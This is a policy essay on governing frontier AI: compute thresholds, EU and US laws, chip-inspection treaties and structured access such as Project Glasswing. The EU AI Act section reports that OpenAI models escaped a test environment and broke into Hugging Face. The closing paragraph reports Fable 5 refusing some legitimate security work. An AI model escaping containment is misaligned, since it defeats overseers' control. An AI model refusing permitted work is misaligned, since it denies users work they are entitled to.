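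Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports the first forecast, but starts from investment in the largest training run instead of total computing. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. Its median projection for the start of 2030 is over 200.

Kumar and Manning also ran their model on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had used data from those years to build the model. Later counts are a fairer test. The median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by mid-2025. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models by then, but about 30 of them already existed when Kumar and Manning published, and Epoch AI could not rule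 out that another 22 also exceeded the threshold. It put two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, slightly fewer than the forecast implies. Its list ends in mid-2025, so it cannot yet be used to check the forecast for the end of 2026.

Twelve developers produced the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced 19 of them. A regulator who reviews every model therefore has nearly three times as many cases as one who reviews every company.

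Neither count matches what a law would cover. Kumar and Manning point out that their totals include models released only in China, which European and American rules would not apply to, and video generators, which may not qualify as general-purpose models. The forecast also leaves out firms that modify someone else's model, though a law may apply to them.

### Why the relative threshold looks so stable

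The flat last row of the table follows largely from an assumption about how concentrated AI training will be. Suppose that the largest run takes a share L of a year's training compute. In Kumar and Manning's typical case, the compute spent on models up to a given size is proportional to that size. The expected number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is then

N = ln(10) / L ≈ 2.3 / L

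Their middle value for L, the largest run's share of all training compute, is about 16%, which gives 14 or 15 models. A share of 50% would give about five models, and 5% would give 46. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so industry growth doesn't change the count as long as L stays the same.

The regulator's caseload may not stay stable. Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 and 56 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The caseload can also jump when the largest run stops growing. GPT-4o, the largest new model Kumar and Manning record for 2024, used less compute than Google's Gemini Ultra had a year earlier. Competitors had time to catch up, and Kumar and Manning's model estimates that 31 releases that year were within a factor of ten of the largest run, about twice the usual number.

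### The dilemma

A relative threshold keeps the caseload manageable by excluding older capabilities, even those that remain dangerous. An absolute threshold covers them for longer, but the caseload grows, and the capabilities eventually fall below this threshold too as the compute needed to achieve them declines.

The time each threshold buys is easy to calculate. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of C operations, that the compute needed to match it falls a-fold each year, and that the largest run grows g-fold each year. Someone can train a model with this capability below an absolute threshold T after

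t = log(C / T) / log(a)

years. If the line is instead set at a tenth of the largest run, it rises while the required compute falls, and the wait is

t = log(10) / log(a × g)

The table is based on a capability that first appears at 10^27 operations, an absolute threshold of 10^25 operations, and a frontier that grows fourfold each year. The rates of saving come from the range of estimates in the previous section.

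| Yearly saving in compute | Years until it escapes an absolute threshold | Years until it escapes a relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The relative threshold stops covering the capability within about fifteen months in every case. Even if algorithms stopped improving, the threshold would rise past the original 10^27 operations after 20 months, and a new developer could then repeat the original training run without any oversight.

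This may be acceptable for capabilities that society can prepare for quickly, such as writing phishing emails. It is much less acceptable for help with biological weapons, because a three-year-old model could still be as dangerous as it was when it was released.

The absolute threshold does better on this measure, but its advantage is smaller for capabilities that first appear just above it. If a dangerous capability first appears at 2 × 10^25 operations and the compute needed to reach it falls 3-fold each year, that requirement drops below a threshold of 10^25 in under eight months.

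### Gains that training compute does not measure

Both calculations assume that a model's abilities are fixed when training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three ways to make a finished model more capable. Users can let it compute for longer on each problem, combine it with restricted assets such as classified data, or build a scaffold around it, which is a system with software tools and several copies of the model working together.

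Using more computing to produce an answer can greatly improve a model's performance. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that repeatedly combines its own attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model answering in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. That hundredfold difference is enough to take a model from ten times above the EU's line to ten times below it.

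Scaffolds, the software built around a model, also make licensing difficult, because a regulator who tests a model before release can't examine a scaffold that someone invents six months later. Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Google also developed the underlying model, but outside groups have since built similar systems. Once inventors publish a scaffold's design, it spreads freely.

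Even without such additions, small models may already be good enough for some kinds of harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also broke historical cases of fraud and disinformation into tasks, such as writing posts or cloning a voice, and measured the computing each task required with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, could supply enough computing for every campaign, even at the high estimates.

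Lowering the limits on computing enough to stop the fraudsters would also stop biologists and call centres. Puri tested the idea by measuring five ordinary workloads, including protein-structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls, and found that each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

Puri's campaigns involve deepfakes, scams and propaganda, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry them out. Supporters of thresholds can reasonably answer that they never meant the 10^25 threshold to stop voice-cloning fraud. The result matters more as a warning about more serious capabilities, because lowering the threshold will be just as burdensome when one of them fits into a small model.

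### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider doesn't need permission to train or release the model, so these requirements are not a licence.

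The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself with access to the source code, and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

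The office quickly used the first power, sending formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to over 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. That number covers providers of general-purpose models of any size, so it doesn't show how many are above the threshold.

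Staffing is close to one official per model. Politis reports in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that the two units enforcing these rules employ 71 people and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above the threshold at the end of 2026 and 117 a year later, so recruitment would roughly keep up. But at the top of their 90% interval for 2027, there would be about 111 officials for 201 models.

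The ratio overstates the office's capacity in other ways too. The same officials also oversee companies whose models fall below the threshold, and only about 40 people work in the AI safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. On the other hand, some models in the forecast will never reach the European market. The early caseload is also lighter because models already on sale before August 2025 have a transitional period, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) points out.

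The Act also has a gap before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Yet the number of actors is smallest in this early period, when only the developer has the model.

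American states have set a higher compute threshold and added a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure but allows only 72 hours for reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

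These laws probably cover very few companies. If developers above the 10^26 threshold average as many models each as the developers on Epoch AI's list, the forecast of 24 models for the end of 2026 implies about nine developers worldwide, and some of them may not meet the revenue test. A regulator can know that many companies well, but the revenue test also lets a start-up that relies on investors' money rather than revenue train a frontier model in California without having to publish a safety framework.

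All of these laws depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which examines the EU Act and its American counterpart of 2023, finds no independent technical means of checking reported training compute or discovering an undeclared run. Journalists, employees and rivals may expose a false report when there are only a dozen prominent firms, but that informal check would become much weaker with hundreds of obscure developers.

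### The American restrictions of June 2026

Executive Order 14110, signed in 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. When a new danger appeared the following year, the administration had no established procedure for handling it.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts the US government's response to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. Figures close to Silicon Valley objected, and in early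 June the White House issued an executive order that instead set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them.

Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

The episode shows that a government can restrict a capability quickly when two domestic companies control it. The administration needed no inspectors or treaty because it knew which companies to contact. With dozens of developers, it would need published criteria and staff to apply them. With thousands, it couldn't issue individual orders.

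Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard the process as arbitrary even with only two companies involved. The standards were unknown, the legal authority was contested, and a company's relations with the White House may have mattered as much as the safety of its product. They add that a developer who discovers that its next model can help make biological weapons may keep quiet if speaking up could lead to a sudden ban. Controls on release also don't affect models that a company uses only internally.

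Supporters of licensing can cite the same events in their favor. Most of these complaints are about improvisation, and a standing regulator with published tests and a right of appeal would address several of them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some form of government review is probably necessary, but worry that a strict licensing system would stifle innovation and weaken American firms against Chinese ones. They prefer to start with voluntary reviews at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of AI expertise. A permanent authority is still a possibility. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions an August report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

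A standing regulator would still have trouble controlling foreign developers. According to Anthropic, the vulnerability that prompted the ban was common across many openly available models. If that is correct, the ban kept Mythos from its customers but left similar abilities available elsewhere. The US government could forbid American companies to publish or host a dangerous open-weight model, but it couldn't stop someone in another country from downloading one that a Chinese company released.

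The EU has more leverage over foreign firms because its AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Companies with large European sales therefore have a strong reason to obey, but a developer with no sales there can ignore the fines. Regulators also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Updating the thresholds

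The simplest response to the dilemma is for governments to change the threshold. The Commission can legally update the EU's threshold, though the Act contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the higher threshold would cover 24 models at the end of 2026 instead of 77. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission hadn't committed to a change as of April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

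Heim and Koessler see good reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. It makes sense to raise it if models just above the line prove harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers who can't afford to comply, and to lower it if better algorithms have made smaller training runs dangerous. The right threshold also depends on society's defences and the number of people with bad intentions.

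The forecast's median count is 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. A regulator could therefore keep its cumulative caseload near 25 models by raising the threshold tenfold every two years. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall to a ninth of its level over the same two years to keep covering that capability. After two years, the threshold that keeps the caseload steady would be 90 times the one that tracks capability, and after four years it would be 8,100 times as high.

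Drafts of international agreements differ almost as widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. These four would make training illegal above a limit that ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of them also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, at 10^22 in the strictest and 10^25 in the other two. The strictest proposal leaves more room for algorithmic progress, but a licensing office using its 10^22 threshold would have had hundreds of models to handle from the start, since Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025.

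### Testing capabilities and regulating whole companies

A second reply is to regulate models by what they can do. Tests of hacking ability or biological knowledge measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, and they could catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses. Heim and Koessler favour using compute to decide which models get tested. But models below the threshold would then go untested, so a regulator would have to look for small dangerous models separately.

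The search might be manageable. Epoch AI found many of the large models on its list by looking at public leaderboards and downloads, and a regulator could use the same sources to pick out small models with surprisingly high scores. This would find models whose developers publish them and want attention, but not a model that someone trains privately for criminal use.

The tests are also getting harder to design, because a safe result today may not hold once someone adds a better scaffold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do in general. Testers could then separate the abilities available to a lone hobbyist from those that only a state could extract. Open-weight models need stricter tests, since attackers can remove their safeguards after release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins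 warn that the bar for approving such a model may become prohibitively high.

Regulators could also write rules for whole companies. Such rules can cover a company's security, its internal use of unreleased models and its response to incidents, however much compute went into each product. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance and recommend it as a complement to rules on models. The revenue tests in the American state laws are a partial step toward it, though a company still becomes subject to those laws by training a model above the compute threshold.

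Company-wide rules solve part of the dilemma. The regulator's caseload grows with the number of firms instead of the number of models, and a large developer's smaller models stay under supervision even after the frontier has moved far ahead of them. The rules would also cover the pre-release testing that the EU's AI Act generally exempts. They do little about a capability once it spreads beyond the supervised companies, because the regulator has no records on a firm that trains a cheap equivalent or a user who improves a downloaded model. Goemans and colleagues therefore also propose rules for cloud providers, whose customers include small developers that can't afford their own hardware and rent it instead.

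## Inspecting chips and data centres to keep the number small

Licensing rules mostly let the market determine how many capable actors there are. Supporters of non-proliferation want governments to limit the number, mainly by controlling the specialised chips that large training runs require. They argue that some capabilities are too dangerous for many actors to have, because a single misuse could be catastrophic. They want governments to act while training still requires a huge, visible installation, because they believe the number can't be reduced later.

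Supporters disagree about how small the number should be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that the great powers will have advanced AI, and expect them to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Because terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, Hendrycks and his co-authors would deny them the capability altogether, treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, which rival states have cooperated to keep away from terrorists. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

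In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would keep the number of actors building superintelligence at zero until researchers know how to do it safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect this could take decades of waiting, and consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Barnett, one of the co-authors, makes a more limited argument in *The Closing Window* that governments that see no need to restrain AI today should still protect their ability to do so later.

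### What the treaty would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The version by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers seeking approval would have to show inspectors their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Because the largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, the ban would end frontier training. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

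To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The treaty measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of clusters between 16 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

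The limit of 16 follows from the limit on training. An H100 running at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the ban after

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. They would reach the 10^22 threshold for approval in a week.

Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones, because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop production.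 China's emerging chip industry makes Western export controls less effective, but it would be less of a problem under a treaty that China had joined.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar system based on export licences. A seller would name the chips and the buyer, officials would be notified of every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut down if someone moved it across a border. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not stop it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, so their proposed treaty starts with on-site inspectors.

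Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to check what the chips are doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training but still let finished models run. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

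This check may be getting harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones, so much of the work is running the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes one such project in which generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. An inspector who looked only at the chips generating the attempts might mistake their work for ordinary use.

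Controls on chips alone would not stop algorithms from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on computing would dramatically slow the search for better algorithms. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

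The number of people to watch depends on who could make a dangerous discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure. A researcher can also take an idea to another country without creating the power demand or sales records that a cluster of chips does.

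The regime also needs nearly every country with significant AI capacity to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would give the American and Chinese governments a veto over its technical body and let each continue its own intelligence gathering alongside joint inspections. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and Barnett accepts that extreme cases might call for military force.

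Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could check compliance. The treaty's inspections address the problem of checking compliance, but not military demand. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Still, a government that is obeying the rules may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its military data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow less invasive checks there, and concede that unequal treatment might make the treaty look unfair.

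### Why the regime depends on scale

Inspection is practical only because frontier training takes place at a small number of very large sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized city. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems. Companies owned 80% of their total performance, and 75% of it was in the United States and 15% in China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore inspect about 90% of the recorded capacity, although the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total.

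Inspectors cannot realistically watch every machine able to run a finished model, because it takes so few chips. The treaty exempts a cluster of sixteen H100s from registration. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, and the largest open-weight models take up about 1,000, so it could run the best open models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they don't consider those models catastrophic, but the same cluster could run a more dangerous successor if someone published its weights.

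The treaty therefore has to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and large data centres leave little time to intervene if a state breaks the rules. At the speed per chip assumed above, Colossus 2 would pass 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes and 10^27 in about eight days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and their factories could extend this warning time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

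### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

The smaller the largest permitted cluster, the more sites inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which large clusters are rare and the number of clusters rises steadily as the size falls. They fitted it to the data from Pilz and colleagues. A rough version can start from more recent figures. Epoch AI lists five sites with at least 769,000 H100-equivalents, so the number of sites above a size s is

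N(s) = 5 × (769,000 / s)^b

The exponent b sets how fast the number grows. If b is 1, cutting the size tenfold produces ten times as many sites, and if b is 0.6 it produces about four times as many.

The world's total stock of chips helps show which value of b is realistic. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI puts the number sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The formula comes close to this when b is 0.8, giving about 18 million in clusters of 16 or more. It gives 11 million when b is 0.6 and 46 million when b is 1, so the outer columns of this table are best read as low and high cases.

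| Largest permitted cluster (H100-equivalents) | Sites if b = 0.6 | Sites if b = 0.8 | Sites if b = 1 | Share of clustered chips covered (b = 0.8) | Time for this cluster to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 | 26 | 38 | 54% | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 68 | 160 | 380 | 75% | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 270 | 1,000 | 3,800 | 88% | 12 days |
| 100 | 1,100 | 6,400 | 38,000 | 96% | 4 months |
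| 16 | 3,200 | 28,000 | 240,000 | 100% | 2 years |

In the middle case, inspectors who visited 160 sites would cover three-quarters of the chips. To cover the rest, they would have to find almost 28,000 more sites. They couldn't ignore the small ones, because clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents would together hold about 2.3 million, more than Colossus 2. Scher and colleagues likewise say that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

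The example assumes that each site has one cluster and that the same pattern holds from the largest data centres down to a rack in an office. The site figures are also more recent than the stock figure. If the stock has since grown to 30 million and the extra chips are all in smaller clusters, b rises to about 0.92 and the number of sites with more than 16 chips rises to roughly 100,000. The count of small clusters is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, and much less certain than the count of large ones.

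Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and sites with 10,000 probably are too, since both stand out in satellite images and power data. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100, where the search would depend on sales records, informers and mandatory reporting. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but according to an appendix to the same document, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to last until the second year.

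### Smuggling, scattered training and better algorithms

Some chips are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China, a wide range because nobody has a reliable count. Even 100,000 H100s at one site would pass the treaty's limit in about three hours and could perform 10^27 operations in four months. A site that size would be hard to hide. A large number of smuggled chips kept in small groups would be harder to find, because neither satellites nor sales records would reveal them.

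Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Each site usually trains its own copy of the model for a while before the results are combined, which greatly reduces the data the sites have to exchange. Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as the same run in a single data centre.

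Groups that openly pool computers over the internet have trained models with 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models used. The computation used in these projects has grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates the projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could at its peak have supplied a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

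However, the treaty's limit is much lower than the frontier. The largest of these runs already came within a factor of two of 10^24 operations, and the biggest active network that Epoch AI found could perform that many in about 13 days. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how far regulators can rely on controlling large data centres.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, suggests through simulations that scattered training costs more but can defeat rules based on cluster size. It therefore recommends chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on memory. Large companies may also link their data centres to get around local power shortages. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a run across a dozen sites that would draw 10 gigawatts in total. Each site would still be large enough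 to find, so this would not undermine the treaty in the same way.

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a dangerous capability threefold a year, the permitted cluster has to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in two and a half years, or in a little over one year if the computing needed fell tenfold a year. In the middle case of the table, each threefold cut in the limit also multiplies the number of sites by 2.4. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research.

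### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need much less training compute, or gain ability from longer running; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate and copy itself without human help |
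| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; advances in scattered training; failure of research limits; public dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

These are Barnett's judgements alone, with no estimate of how likely each development is, but the ranking still suggests what to protect first. Governments can replace a weak inspection agency, but they can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Deleting a model is nearly as hard, because training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved versions, and no known method lets a developer prove to a rival that none remain.

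A reversible failure can still do permanent damage. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other 14 developments, including tampering with chip monitors, could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. Inspectors might discover and stop the tampering within months, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist. Barnett defines such models broadly, including systems that could greatly speed up AI research or that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe.

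### The missing bottleneck and the cost of surveillance

Many critics doubt that chips can be controlled the way enriched uranium is. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes nuclear weapons easier to control. Colossus 2 plainly has such a footprint, but a cluster of 16 H100s, whose chips draw about 11 kilowatts, does not. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines when data from the power grid could reveal sites that small.

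Another weakness of the comparison with uranium is that every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, whereas people can copy the model from a single training run without limit.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that controls on computing depend on three assumptions that may not last: powerful models need huge data centres, few companies can afford them, and regulators can see them. Small, hidden or open-weight models break these assumptions, as do training across scattered sites and improvements made after training. Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest sceptic, goes further, arguing that governing AI computing would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. That overstates the difficulty as long as dangerous training needs more chips than scattered small clusters can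 supply, but it becomes more accurate as the computing required falls.

The measures are also intrusive. Governments would keep records of chip sales, question researchers about their work and reward informers. Barnett suggests internet providers might look for traffic patterns typical of training spread across many sites. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, worries that broad restrictions could shut poorer countries out of AI development. The treaty's executive council would start with only two members, the United States and China.

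Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but much weaker if the same powers are meant to control a lesser capability, such as writing software exploits.

Their other reply concerns timing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) expects a regime could exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI needs very little computing power. Going by the table of sites, a government that could safely permit clusters of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to watch a few hundred sites at most. If it waited until clusters of 16 were dangerous, it would have to watch tens of thousands, and later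 it might have to monitor personal computers.

Acting early also has a downside, because governments would give up the benefits of better AI before they had clear evidence of the danger. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and takes this as a reason for caution. An opponent can just as reasonably argue that this uncertainty makes a decades-long ban hard to justify.

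The steps Barnett recommends now would not halt AI development, and the dispute over them is narrower. Governments would locate existing chips, require location tracking on new ones, limit exports of chip-making equipment and learn more about what companies are building. They would also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from cloud providers instead. This would keep the hardware in a few large sites while letting many people use it, but it would make small developers dependent on a handful of companies.

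## Structured access: controlling use without sharing the model

Controls on chips limit who can train a dangerous model, but a developer that has trained one still has to decide who may use it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights, runs the model on computers it controls, and lets customers send requests to it. Laboratories that print DNA to order similarly keep the printer and screen each order.

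*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why withholding part of a design is a poor substitute for controlling access. Someone who receives instructions for a technology with good and bad uses either knows too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not get replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

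Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or simply turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Use controls do little without them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the limits. Shevlane also considers locked copies that run on the user's machine, for example with encrypted weights that need a secret key, but calls this an uphill struggle.

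A request to a hosted model now passes through several checks. The provider verifies the customer's identity and assigns a level of permission. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and programs called classifiers screen traffic for signs of misuse. The provider usually stores conversations for a while so it can investigate suspicious ones. It can close the customer's account, or tighten the rules for everyone if a capability proves more dangerous than expected.

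### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used this approach in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

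In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose them mainly for what they protect, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Yet Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many as it had let into the project.

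A week later, Anthropic began selling one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which passed risky questions about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model. Only approved organisations could get Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would turn away some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

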